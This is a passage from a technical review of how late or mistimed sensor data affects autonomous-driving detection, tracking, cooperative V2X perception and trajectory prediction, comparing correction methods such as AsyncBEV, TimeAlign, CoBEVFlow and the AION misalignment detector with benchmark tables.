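Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking depends less on precise 3D boxes than on recognising the same car from one frame to the next, and that images contain more detail for this than a sparse point cloud. When the images are late, the model may attach the appearance of the background or another car to a LiDAR object, which would explain the identity switches.

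A tracker that links boxes mainly by position should instead depend on LiDAR because its detector does. UniLION provides some indirect evidence that the MMF-JDT result is limited in this way. On nuScenes, the version trained on both sensors and past frames scored 76.5 on AMOTA, which averages MOTA over different confidence thresholds, and 70.6 without images. Its tracking therefore needed images much less than MMF-JDT's appears to. One tracker on one dataset is too little evidence to say that late images are generally worse for tracking.

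Random delays also harmmed MMF-JDT's tracking much more than constant ones. When both sensors were a constant five frames late, it lost 1.4% of its MOTA. With random delays of up to five frames, which differed between the sensors and broke the order of the frames, it lost 60.5%.

The small loss under a constant delay is surprising, because cars often move several metres in half a second. The tracking score therefore seems to measure whether the inputs are consistent with each other and in the right order, without fully penalising their age. A planner using those tracks would still need to account for the half-second delay.

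## How can a model tolerate or detect late sensor data?

A detector can recover most of the accuracy it loses to late LiDAR scans if it is given their age. With a correction network called AsyncBEV, the detector CMT scores 70.0 NDS on scans that are half a second late, compared with 63.3 with ego-motion compensation alone and 72.9 on synchronised data. Simpler corrections recover less and usually reduce accuracy more when the data is on time. Most corrections depend on correct timestamps. When a timestamp is wrong, the system has to detect the mismatch from the images and point clouds themselves.

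### Training on delayed data

The simplest fix is to add late data to the detector's training without changing its design. *Timely Fusion of Surround Radar/Lidar for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) did this with MVDNet, a detector that fuses radar and LiDAR. After training on a mix of time offsets, MVDNet was almost as accurate when the radar and LiDAR data were one to five LiDAR frames apart as the original model was with aligned frames.

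Wang and colleagues tried the same approach with cameras and LiDAR, fine-tuning CMT and UniBEV on LiDAR scans with delays sampled uniformly from 0 to 0.5 s. On scans 0.5 s late, CMT then scored 67.6 NDS, 4.3 points more than with ego-motion compensation. For moving objects, its score rose from 26.8 to 41.5.

The retrained CMT received neither the time offset nor the car's movement, so it must have inferred the displacement from the sensor data. The images show where objects are now. LiDAR input usually combines several turns of the sensor, so a moving car leaves a trail that reveals its speed.

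After the same training, UniBEV lost 6.5 points on synchronised data and scored 54.5 on scans 0.5 s late, 4.4 points below compensation alone. This may be because UniBEV combines features cell by cell, while CMT's queries can gather information from several places. Training UniBEV on delayed data with compensation switched on worked much better, giving 63.1 on synchronised data and 61.1 at 0.5 s, which suggests that a network gains little from learning a shift the car can calculate from its own pose.

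The share of training data that is late may matter too. Wang and colleagues used the scan closest to each random delay. Because scans are 50 ms apart, only about 5% of their training samples would have had no delay.

### Giving each point its time offset

Engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox used far less late data and also told the network how old each point was. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, describe a detector that processes one camera view at a time together with LiDAR and radar points. The software first corrects each point for the car's own movement. It then adds one number to the point's input features:

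time offset of point i = T_C − T_i

Here *T_C* is the time the image was captured and *T_i* is the time the point was captured. A point captured 60 ms before the image gets a value of 0.06 s. The network can learn that other road users have had more time to move when the offset is larger.

To find realistic delays, the group examined a 30-minute log from one of its cars, recorded in a busy area chosen to strain the car's computer. When all data is on time, each image is captured at most 100 ms before the matching LiDAR rotation ends. The log also contained image-LiDAR pairs outside this range, in which either the camera or the LiDAR was one frame (about 100 ms) late. Delays between radar and LiDAR also stayed within one frame.

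The group simulated these delays in four steps:

1. They kept the LiDAR scan and its labels unchanged.
2. They calculated when a synchronised camera would have captured its image, based on the angle of the laser.
3. They shifted that time by a random amount between −100 and +100 ms and took the closest image. An older image imitates a late camera, and a newer one imitates a late LiDAR.
4. They shifted the radar data independently.

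The log therefore determined the maximum delay but not how often each delay occurred. Fan and colleagues report that matching the log exactly is unnecessary. Their detector performed best when the added stale data amounted to about 1% of the original data. Adding about 20% reduced accuracy on both synchronised and stale data. The main experiment used 1.25%. With cameras running at 10 Hz, about half of the random shifts would return the synchronised image, so only about 0.6% of training samples would have had a mistimed image.

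The table gives F1 scores in per cent on Zoox's private data.

| Camera images in the test | Training data | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Synchronised only | 52.8 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| On time | Stale data added | 52.4 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| 100 ms late | Synchronised only | 36.6 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| 100 ms late | Stale data added | 52.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| None | Synchronised only | 52.9 | 30.1 | 30.9 |

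Both models received the time offsets, so the gain came from training on stale data. An offset input doesn't help a network that wasn't trained on large offsets.

The offset input may even have made the first model worse. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in 100 ms, which seems too little to reduce the F1 score from 28.2 to 6.3 when the car's own movement is already corrected. Offset values unlike those in training could have degraded the network's output, but the experiment has no model without the offset input for comparison.

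The last row is also a reason for caution, because the first model did about as well without any images as with on-time ones. Its cameras therefore contributed little to these scores. Fan and colleagues also trained for late LiDAR but report scores only for late images. They say that removing LiDAR does much more damage. They advise using stale data up to a limit, for example 150 ms, and dropping the sensor beyond that.

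Wang and colleagues re-implemented the offset input in CMT. On scans 0.5 s late, CMT with the offset scored 66.2 NDS, slightly less than the 67.6 it reached by training on delays without an offset. Their test used a different detector from Zoox's, delays five times as long and far more late training data, so it provides little evidence of how well Zoox's own system works.

### Predicting features forward

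A detector can also use earlier scans to predict what the missing one would have shown. Song, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Timealign*, built such a method on GraphBEV, a fusion detector designed to tolerate spatial misalignment. (This is a different Song from the lead author of the 2024 robustness survey.)

TimeAlign takes the current images and the LiDAR scans from the last four time steps. A recurrent network starts with features from the oldest scan, predicts those of the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the present. It learns by comparing each prediction with the features of the real scan. A second network compares both the prediction and the newest available scan with the current image features, adjusts their positions and merges them. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that combines a prediction with a measurement.

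The table shows average precision on a small nuScenes test set, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and LiDAR data | Car | Truck | Bus | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphBEV, on time | 82.3 | 59.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 |
| GraphBEV, one frame late | 59.5 | 47.7 | 30.6 | 61.3 |
| TimeAlign, on time | 78.9 | 59.7 | 92.7 | 84.0 |
| TimeAlign, one frame late | 65.6 | 51.3 | 76.9 | 75.9 |

GraphBEV's tolerance of spatial misalignment did not protect it from delay, which displaces each moving object differently.

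TimeAlign recovered 6.1 of the 22.8 points that GraphBEV had lost on cars. The much larger gain for buses may depend on only a few vehicles, given the size of the test set. TimeAlign was trained on randomly delayed scans and GraphBEV was not, so some of the improvement could come from the training data rather than the prediction.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *StreamingFlow*, removed the need to pair sensor readings at all. Their model forecasts which cells of a bird's-eye map will be occupied over the next two seconds. It keeps one set of map features, *h*, and updates them whenever a reading from either sensor arrives. Between readings, the features change at a learned rate:

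dh/dt = (1 − z)(g − h)

The network calculates a target value *g* for each feature *h*, and a gate *z* between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly *h* moves towards the target. If *h* is 0.2, *g* is 0.8 and *z* is 0.5, *h* rises at a rate of 0.3, so a time step of 0.05 raises it to 0.215. Because the steps can have any length, the model can carry its features forward to the exact time of the next reading.

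The group trained the model on LiDAR data sampled every 0.2 s and images sampled every 0.5 s. Doubling one or both rates during testing changed its accuracy by less than one point. This shows the model tolerates different frame rates, but the test didn't include readings that arrived late.

Wang and colleagues ran that test by adding StreamingFlow's prediction module to UniBEV. With LiDAR 0.5 s late, the combined model scored 34.4 NDS on moving objects, compared with 25.9 for compensation alone, but 53.1 on static objects, compared with 62.2. It ran at 1.0 frames per second, compared with 2.8 for UniBEV alone, because it has to process every reading in the sequence.

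### Moving old features into place

AsyncBEV, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, needs only the latest reading from each sensor. It estimates how fast the contents of each map cell are moving and shifts the old features accordingly. With *F_C* as the image features, *F_L* as the late LiDAR features and Δt as the known time offset,

velocity of each cell = network(F_C, F_L)

displacement of each cell = velocity × Δt

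If a scan is 0.25 s late, a car moving at 12 m/s is displaced by 3 m. AsyncBEV shifts the LiDAR tokens or map cells in the same way as ego-motion compensation. It adds its shift to the compensation shift, so the network only has to estimate the movement of other road users.

Because the predicted velocity is multiplied by Δt, the displacement is zero when the data are synchronised, and the features stay where they are. At 50 ms, a speed error of 1 m/s misplaces an object by only 5 cm. Wang and colleagues also tried a network that takes Δt as an input and predicts the displacement directly. With UniBEV, it scored 64.2 NDS on synchronised data and 62.5 at 0.5 s, compared with 65.7 and 63.3 for the velocity version.

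The group calculated the true displacements for training from labelled boxes of the same object at both times. They averaged the error separately for three speed ranges so that the many static cells didn't outweigh the moving ones. They also fine-tuned the part of the detector that outputs boxes, except in a second version, where they froze the whole detector and trained only AsyncBEV.

This table compares the repairs with LiDAR late and images on time. All scores are NDS.

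| Detector and repair | On time | 0.25 s late | 0.5 s late | Moving, on time | Moving, 0.25 s | Moving, 0.5 s | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, compensation only | 72.9 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 6.7 |
| CMT, trained on delays | 71.5 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 41.5 | 6.7 |
| CMT, Zoox's offset input | 70.6 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 6.7 |
| CMT, AsyncBEV | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 6.3 |
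| CMT, AsyncBEV, frozen detector | 73.0 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 6.3 |
| UniBEV, compensation only | 66.7 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 2.8 |
| UniBEV, trained on delays | 60.2 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 2.8 |
| UniBEV, StreamingFlow | 64.2 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 1.0 |
| UniBEV, AsyncBEV | 65.7 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 2.7 |
| UniBEV, AsyncBEV, frozen detector | 66.7 | 65.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 39.6 | 33.8 | 2.7 |

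AsyncBEV helps most with moving objects. When the LiDAR scan was 0.5 s late, it raised CMT's score on them from 26.8 to 43.4. CMT scored 28.3 on moving objects without LiDAR, so with AsyncBEV a scan half a second old is clearly better than none. When the images were 0.5 s late instead, CMT with AsyncBEV scored 72.3 overall, almost as high as with no delay.

AsyncBEV adds about 9 ms per frame to CMT on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. CMT alone takes about 150 ms per frame on the same hardware, so its output is already out of date by more than many of the sensor delays that AsyncBEV corrects.

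Most of the velocity information seems to come from the late scan itself. UniBEV scored 63.0 at 0.5 s when the network received only the late LiDAR features and was trained without the labelled displacements, compared with 63.3 for the full version.

Constant velocity is also only an approximation, so a car braking at 6 m/s² ends up 0.75 m short of its predicted position after 0.5 s. AsyncBEV assumes that one sensor is always on time, and the experiments treat all six cameras as one sensor with one timestamp. Wang and colleagues suggest pairing each additional late sensor with the on-time one, but haven't tested this.

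### The price on synchronised data

Cars in normal operation mostly receive data that is close to on time, so a small loss on synchronised data can outweigh a large gain on late data. If a repair costs *c* points on synchronised data and gains *g* points on late data, it raises the average score only when the share of late scans is above

c / (c + g)

Compared with compensation alone, and with scans 0.25 s late, training CMT on delays costs 1.4 points and gains 3.4. It pays off only if more than 29% of scans are late. For the re-implemented offset input the figure is 42%, and for the standard AsyncBEV it is 8%. With a frozen detector, AsyncBEV costs nothing on synchronised data and pays off at any share. For UniBEV, training on delays and StreamingFlow score below compensation both on time and at 0.25 s, so no share of late scans would justify them by this measure. (The calculation is approximate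 because NDS scores from different conditions don't average exactly.)

Wang and colleagues recommend the standard version of AsyncBEV because it scores better on long delays. For CMT at a 0.25 s delay, though, it beats the frozen version by only 0.1 points and loses 0.5 points on synchronised data. The frozen version seems better for a car whose scans are rarely more than 0.25 s late.

The other studies also report some loss of accuracy. TimeAlign lost 3.4 points of average precision on cars and 5.3 on buses when the data was on time. In StreamingFlow's original test, the overlap between predicted and true occupied cells was 2.4 points lower on nuScenes than with ordinary synchronised fusion, but 2.3 points higher on Lyft L5, another driving dataset. Zoox's training lowered F1 by 0.4 points on cars and 1.3 on cyclists, but raised it by 0.3 on pedestrians. These small losses are consistent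 with the small share of stale data in Zoox's training set, although its detector and metric differ too much from CMT's for a direct comparison.

### When the timestamp is wrong

AsyncBEV and the Zoox method both calculate the time offset, Δt, from timestamps. If a scan is 250 ms old but carries a current timestamp, Δt is zero. AsyncBEV multiplies its correction by Δt, which keeps synchronised data unchanged but also leaves this late scan uncorrected. The Zoox network likewise receives an offset of zero for the old points, and ego-motion compensation fails because it uses the same incorrect timestamp.

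A smaller timestamp error still leaves moving objects partly out of place, even if AsyncBEV predicts their speed perfectly. A timestamp that is too old is just as harmful, because the software then shifts good data out of place.

Sometimes a system can only estimate the offset. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes a remote-driving system that sends LiDAR features over 5G to a nearby server. The server estimates the transmission delay and adjusts the features' coordinates before CMT fuses them with the images. Since 5G delays fluctuate, the estimate may be off, and the correction can only be as accurate as the estimate.

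A detector trained on delays without an offset input is less vulnerable to wrong timestamps because it doesn't use the offset. CMT trained this way should therefore keep its 67.6 NDS at a 0.5 s delay even if the late scan has a current timestamp, whereas compensation would leave CMT at 43.2. TimeAlign also compares the newest scan with the images, but it still needs correct poses to align the earlier scans.

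### Checking the content itself

Shahriar and colleagues point out that older checks for implausible objects miss a late scan because everything in it is real. The same group then built AION, which checks whether the camera and LiDAR data come from the same moment (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*). They designed it to catch deliberate timestamp tampering but also tested it on patterns that imitate ordinary faults.

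AION converts the features of each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same moment and different when they don't. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the penalty for similarity grows with the number of frames between them, *k*:

penalty weight = tanh(k / τ)

If the constant τ is 2, the weight is 0.46 for adjacent frames and 0.99 for frames five apart.

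At run time, AION compares several recent images with several recent scans and puts the similarities in a grid. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity, and AION's anomaly score rises as that total falls. In a simplified case with three images and three scans, an image and a scan from the same moment score 1 and all other pairs score 0. Synchronised data then gives a diagonal path with a total of 3. If every scan is one frame late, the matches move off the diagonal and the best total falls to 2.

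Shahriar and colleagues tested AION on seven timing faults, including frozen streams, jitter, gradual drift and frames in reverse order. They measured AUROC, the probability that a misaligned sequence gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across KITTI and nuScenes, AION averaged 0.949 for camera faults and 0.950 for LiDAR faults. A simple check for irregular gaps between timestamps often scored below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes.

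False alarms must be very rare in a car, so the high averages don't show how many faults AION would catch in practice. The last column of this table gives the share of misaligned nuScenes sequences that AION detected when the alarm threshold allowed fewer than 1% false alarms.

| Affected sensor and fault | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frozen | 0.98 | 49% |
| LiDAR frozen | 0.98 | 49% |
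| One sensor, six other faults | 0.93–0.96 | 25–37% |
| Both sensors, five other faults | 0.91–0.94 | 29–42% |
| Both sensors, frames reversed | 0.51 | 0.9% |
| Both sensors frozen | 0.10 | 0.3% |

At this threshold, AION missed at least half of the misaligned sequences in every case. Several sequences cover each fault, so AION has more than one chance to detect it. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average if the check ran ten times a second.

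AION fails when both sensors freeze together, because their data still match, as they would if the car were parked in an empty street. Its AUROC of 0.10 in this case means that it usually rates frozen data as more normal than real driving. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors or other vehicle signals, which would show that the car is still moving. The often-quoted average AUROC of 0.92 for faults in both sensors excludes frozen and reversed frames.

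AION doesn't change the detector's features, so it doesn't directly affect accuracy on clean data. Each check takes about 3.3 ms on an older consumer graphics card and can run alongside the detector.

### What the car can do after an alarm

On a test bench of small networked computers, Shahriar and colleagues passed a detection result to the planner only if its anomaly score was below a threshold. This blocks bad results, but a false alarm also blocks a good one. When a result is blocked, the planner must continue with older information, and Fan and colleagues warn that skipping frames delays the rest of the system.

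Another option is to ignore the late sensor, but the anomaly score doesn't identify which sensor is late. If the LiDAR is late and the car drops its cameras by mistake, it is left with only the old scan. Even if the car correctly dropped the LiDAR, CMT's NDS would fall to 44.7.

The path through AION's grid could provide the missing offset. The side of the diagonal it falls on shows which sensor is behind, and its distance from the diagonal shows by how many frames. A car could pass that offset to AsyncBEV in place of the faulty timestamp. Shahriar and colleagues haven't tested this, and the estimate would be in whole frames. With frames 100 ms apart, it could be off by up to 50 ms even when AION picks the closest frame, and a car moving at 12 m/s travels 0.6 m in that time.

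## What if the late data come from another vehicle?

A car that uses late data from another vehicle or a roadside unit loses accuracy, but it often still detects more than it would alone. *V2X-Radar* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested V2X-ViT, a model that combines LiDAR features from a car and a roadside unit. Its average precision (AP) fell from 79.35 to 61.87 when the roadside data were 400 ms late, while the car alone scored 29.09. The margin is much smaller on other datasets, and on two of them, delays of up to half a second made some methods worse than using no shared data.

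### What vehicles send each other

Shared perception can show a car what its own sensors can't see, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. It relies on V2X, the radio exchange of data between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside units. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods by what the sender transmits. In early fusion it sends raw sensor data, in intermediate fusion it sends features extracted by a neural network, and in late fusion it sends bounding boxes for detected objects. Industry mostly uses late fusion because it needs the least bandwidth.

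In V2X-Radar, a set of boxes takes 0.003 MB on average, while the features take 0.25 MB for the models CoAlign and HEAL and 1.25 MB for V2X-ViT. Sending these over a 10 Mbit/s link would take about 2 ms, 200 ms and 1 s, respectively.

Shared data also pass through the sender's computer and a radio channel before reaching the receiving car, and congestion or lost packets can delay each message by a different amount. *CoInfra* (2025) notes that researchers test most methods in simulation or with idealised synchronisation, while real systems face random delays and missing messages. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that feature-level fusion without runtime control becomes stale under load.

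Delays can be short if the messages are small. In *CooperDrive* (2026), real vehicles that shared detections took an average of 89 ms in total for perception, localisation, communication and planning. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) selects which features to send and reports a delay of 45 ms from LiDAR capture to fused detection at 1.6 Mbit/s per link. For comparison, *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) lists a maximum latency of 100 ms for warnings about emergency vehicles.

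Each sender also has its own clock and estimate of where it is. Yang and colleagues set the clocks of the car and the roadside unit from satellite time and matched the LiDAR frames closest in time, which kept the time difference between the two platforms below 20 ms. An error in a sender's estimated position or heading displaces every object it reports, in addition to any error caused by delay.

To align an old scan from another vehicle, the receiving car needs to know where that vehicle was when it captured the scan. Roadside units don't move, so if the receiving car knows its own position, parked cars in an old roadside scan still line up and only moving objects are displaced.

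### The V2X-Radar delay test

V2X-Radar's shared-perception data consist of 40 real sequences, each lasting 10 to 25 s. To simulate a delay, Yang and colleagues paired the car's current data with an earlier roadside frame. They measured AP at 50% box overlap, treating cars, buses and trucks as a single class.

| Model and sensor | On time | 100 ms late | 200 ms late | 300 ms late | 400 ms late | Car alone |
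|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT, LiDAR | 79.35 | 73.51 | 67.23 | 64.92 | 61.87 | 29.09 |
| HEAL, LiDAR | 83.00 | 79.66 | 77.08 | 73.83 | 69.52 | 29.09 |
| Late fusion, LiDAR | 65.75 | 62.10 | 59.15 | 53.33 | 47.76 | 29.09 |
| V2X-ViT, cameras | 45.19 | 43.85 | 39.14 | 34.55 | 31.03 | 6.76 |
| HEAL, radar | 29.04 | 25.71 | 23.67 | 22.18 | 20.53 | 9.02 |

When the shared data arrived 400 ms late, V2X-ViT lost about the same share of the improvement it had gained from sharing with either sensor, 35% with LiDAR and 37% with cameras. It kept 78% of its on-time score with LiDAR and 69% with cameras, mostly because the car's own camera contributes very little to the camera version's score.

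The loss is much larger when boxes have to be more precise. At an overlap threshold of 70%, a 100 ms delay lowered V2X-ViT's LiDAR score from 52.15 to 39.06, a loss of 25%, compared with 7% at the 50% threshold. All these scores come from a validation set of only five sequences, so small differences between models may not hold on other data.

### Why the 2023 survey found a smaller loss

Liu, Gao and colleagues report in their survey that V2X-ViT loses less than 4% of its accuracy for every 100 ms of delay. On V2X-Radar, it lost an average of 5.5% of its on-time LiDAR score per 100 ms. These figures understate the gap because the survey used the stricter 70% threshold, at which V2X-ViT lost 25% in the first 100 ms on V2X-Radar.

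The survey's figure comes from V2XSet, a simulated dataset, and from a model fine-tuned on delays of 100 to 500 ms. Yang and colleagues do not mention training on delayed data, and their recordings contain position and calibration errors from real equipment.

The car's own sensors also account for more of the score on V2XSet, where the car alone scores 44.7, or 59% of V2X-ViT's on-time score of 75.6. On V2X-Radar, the share at the same threshold is 14%, so late roadside data can lower the score more. Because the two tests differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from their results which difference matters most.

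Even on V2XSet, a small percentage drop in a model's score can mean losing much of the benefit of sharing data. Random delays of up to 500 ms lowered V2X-ViT's score by 20%, from 75.6 to 60.5, which eliminated 49% of the gain from sharing.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

The survey also compared the three fusion stages under random delays of 0 to 500 ms. In this table, V2X-ViT represents intermediate fusion, and each pair of numbers gives AP with on-time data, then with delayed data.

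| Dataset | Overlap required | Car alone | Early fusion | V2X-ViT | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X-C (real, car and roadside unit) | 50% | 53.9 | 60.8 → 57.9 | 58.3 → 55.1 | 56.8 → 46.1 |
| V2XSet (simulated, cars and roadside units) | 70% | 44.7 | 74.1 → 41.4 | 75.6 → 60.5 | 63.4 → 30.2 |
| V2V4Real (real, two cars) | 50% | 41.6 | 58.7 → 49.5 | 66.2 → 55.2 | 55.0 → 47.8 |

Late fusion did worst on the first two datasets, probably because simple merging rules cannot correct an old box. If a car moves at 10 m/s, a shared box 300 ms old is 3 m behind it and barely overlaps the current box. The software may then keep both boxes and report two cars, or keep only the old box if it has the higher confidence.

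On V2V4Real, however, all three stages lost similar shares of their accuracy, and late fusion kept the most (87%, compared with 84% for early fusion and 83% for V2X-ViT). By contrast, *CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the same dataset early and late fusion decline notably with delays of up to 500 ms, while its own intermediate-fusion model, CoST, stays ahead of the other methods.

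CoST's lead may owe more to its design than to the stage at which it fuses data. It gives the network each sender's delay and speed, and treats its own previous feature map as if it came from another vehicle with a known delay. It was also more accurate with on-time data, scoring 71.0 AP compared with 58.7 for early fusion and 55.0 for late fusion. The paper lists CoST's score at a 100 ms delay as 66.03 at the 70% threshold, but this figure probably belongs to the 50% threshold, since CoST's on-time score at the 70% threshold is 44.0.

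All these tests give each method the same delay, which favours methods with large messages. On V2X-Radar, V2X-ViT at 400 ms (61.87) scored about the same as late fusion at 100 ms (62.10), so it would lose its advantage if its larger messages took 300 ms longer to arrive. On a 10 Mbit/s link, they would take about a second longer. HEAL's smaller messages would add only about 200 ms, and HEAL scored higher at 400 ms than late fusion did on time.

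### Moving old features with CoBEVFlow

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow*, built CoBEVFlow to correct late features by estimating how each object has moved since the sender saw it. It works in four steps:

1. The sender finds the regions of its bird's-eye view that probably contain objects. It transmits the features inside those regions, along with a box for each one.
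2. The receiver compares successive messages from the same sender. It links each region to the nearest one that lies roughly ahead of it or behind it, and discards links that are too long.
3. A network uses the linked positions, headings and capture times to estimate where each object is now.
4. The receiver shifts each region's features to the estimated position and combines them with its own.

Suppose two messages, captured 420 and 300 ms ago, place a car at 40.0 and 41.8 m. The car covered 1.8 m in 120 ms, a speed of 15 m/s. If it has kept that speed, it has moved another 4.5 m since the second message was captured, so its features belong at 46.3 m.

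Messages may arrive at irregular intervals, so the network needs to know when the sender captured each one. CoBEVFlow converts every capture time *t* into a list of *d* numbers:

u(t)₂ₑ = sin(t / 10000^(2e/d)), u(t)₂ₑ₊₁ = cos(t / 10000^(2e/d))

Here *e* counts the sine-cosine pairs. Each pair changes at a different rate, so together they describe both short and long time differences.

Wei and colleagues tested CoBEVFlow on IRV2V, a simulated dataset in which each vehicle's clock is off by up to 50 ms and each capture by up to another 10 ms. With an average delay of 300 ms, CoBEVFlow scored 83.1 AP at 50% overlap, compared with 64.1 for V2X-ViT. At 500 ms, it still scored 81.5. A version that shifted finished boxes instead of features scored 57.1, perhaps because a detector can still compare shifted features with the car's own data.

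The advantage was much smaller on real data. On DAIR-V2X at 300 ms, CoBEVFlow scored 73.8 and V2X-ViT 69.3. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) later tested CoBEVFlow's released code on DAIR-V2X and found no benefit from the motion correction itself. The code deletes all features outside the object regions, and keeping them raised AP at 70% overlap from 59.7 to 61.1. Turning off the motion correction as well left the score at 61.1. The reproduction scored below the published result, so it may understate CoBEVFlow's performance.

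Errors in the estimated tracks are one likely cause. In a separate experiment, Yazgan and colleagues tested their own model with an average delay of 300 ms. It scored 62.2 when they corrected only for the vehicles' known positions. Shifting object features along tracks from human labels raised the score to 64.5, but using tracks from a detector raised it only to 63.1.

### A smaller correction

Yazgan and colleagues therefore keep the old features as the starting point and let a network make limited changes:

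corrected features = B + G × δF

*B* is the latest shared feature map, aligned using the known vehicle positions. A recurrent network uses the last four messages and their ages to help predict the change δF. The gate *G*, between 0 and 1, mostly limits the change to areas where the detector detects signs of an object. The correction is zero at the start of training, so the network begins with *B* and learns only changes that help.

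The table compares this method with LRCP, an earlier method that corrects for delay as it combines features. The scores are AP at 70% overlap on DAIR-V2X, with irregular delays.

| Average delay | LRCP | Temporal residual method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| 100 ms | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| 300 ms | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| 500 ms | 61.1 | 63.5 |

When the data arrived 500 ms late, the residual method's score fell by 2.9 points and LRCP's by 5.8, on a scale from 0 to 100. LRCP still scored slightly higher when the data were on time or 100 ms late, so the residual method mainly suits links with long delays. It also sends about 1 MB per message, compared with 6.45 MB for LRCP.

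The lower on-time score seems to come from the training data. After extra training in which 10% of the samples were synchronised, the residual method scored 66.9 with on-time data, the same as LRCP, and 64.1 with data 500 ms late.

Late shared data can harm tracking more than detection. In *CoopTrack* (2025), a 500 ms delay in roadside data lowered the detection score mAP by 15.3% and the tracking score AMOTA by 31.8%. Predicting the roadside features forward from earlier messages reduced these losses to 3.8% and 6.8%. Like CoBEVFlow and the residual method, this approach depends on correct capture times.

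### When old shared data are worse than none

The delay beyond which a car should ignore shared data depends on the fusion method. On V2XSet, early and late fusion had lost 49% and 54% of their on-time scores by 200 ms, leaving them at about 38 and 29 AP, below the 44.7 AP of the car alone. All the intermediate fusion methods in the survey stayed above 44.7 AP under random delays of up to 500 ms.

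On DAIR-V2X-C, the same random delays pushed late fusion and three of the six intermediate-fusion methods below the car's score of 53.9 without shared data. V2X-ViT stayed above that score by only 1.2 points. No method fell below the car's own score on V2V4Real, or on V2X-Radar at delays of up to 400 ms.

The benefit of fusion also depends on how precisely boxes must be placed. At 70% overlap on DAIR-V2X, with no added delay, Tang and colleagues report 46.6 AP for the car alone, 43.9 for V2X-ViT and 40.3 for late fusion. Only CoST, at 47.3, did better than the car alone. Small position and timing errors in the real recordings may misplace boxes that the car alone would have placed correctly.

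Even if shared data lower the average score, they may still reveal a vehicle that the car can't see. One solution is to stop them from overriding what the car does see. *VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose between the car's boxes and the roadside unit's, but never lets it delete an object that the car detected itself. If the data fail a 300 ms timestamp check, the system uses the car's original box, and it keeps an object that only the roadside unit detected if the detection's confidence is high enough. With a 300 ms delay, its vehicle-side AP fell by 1.7%.

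## How do errors in recorded tracks affect predicted paths?

A trajectory predictor can lose most of its accuracy when its input tracks are noisy, even if it ranks among the best on clean data. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, DeMo++'s minADE rose from 0.61 m to 2.46 m when objects hidden from the car had random position errors of 2 m. Retraining on noisy tracks prevented most of this increase, and a standard smoothing filter prevented much less. However, the test noise probably changed independently from one reading to the next, unlike real satellite-positioning errors. Researchers have hardly tested timing errors in tracks.

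### What a predictor reads from a track

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) tested five predictors on Argoverse 2. The models receive the lane map and past positions, with a speed and heading for every reading. Each model outputs six predicted paths, with a confidence value for each.

Many predictors first convert each track to local coordinates, so that a left turn looks the same wherever it happens. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the road user's latest position and heading as the reference for these coordinates, so an error in that reading changes every coordinate in the history. If the latest heading is wrong by 5 degrees, a point 50 m back along the track moves by about 4.4 m in the model's input. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl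 and Possegger, 2026) uses the first position and heading instead, so there an error in the oldest reading has this effect.

Some datasets provide only positions, so software has to calculate speed and heading from them. *MoCAR* (2026) reports that calculating headings from simple differences between positions in Argoverse 1, an older dataset, gave noisy results.

### Why noise harms speed and heading more than position

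Suppose each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and readings are Δt apart. The speed calculated from two successive positions then has an error of

speed error = √2 σ / Δt

At 10 readings a second, position noise of 0.2 m gives a speed error of about 2.8 m/s. If a predictor carried that speed error forward for 6 s, the predicted path would end about 17 m from the correct position. The position error alone would displace it by only 0.2 m.

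Sideways noise affects the heading in the same way. For a car travelling at speed *v*,

heading error ≈ √2 σ / (v Δt), in radians

When a car's heading is estimated from two successive positions recorded 0.1 s apart, 0.2 m of noise in each position causes a heading error of about 8 degrees at 20 m/s and 16 degrees at 10 m/s. At 2 m/s, the car moves only 0.2 m between readings, so the two positions give almost no information about its direction.

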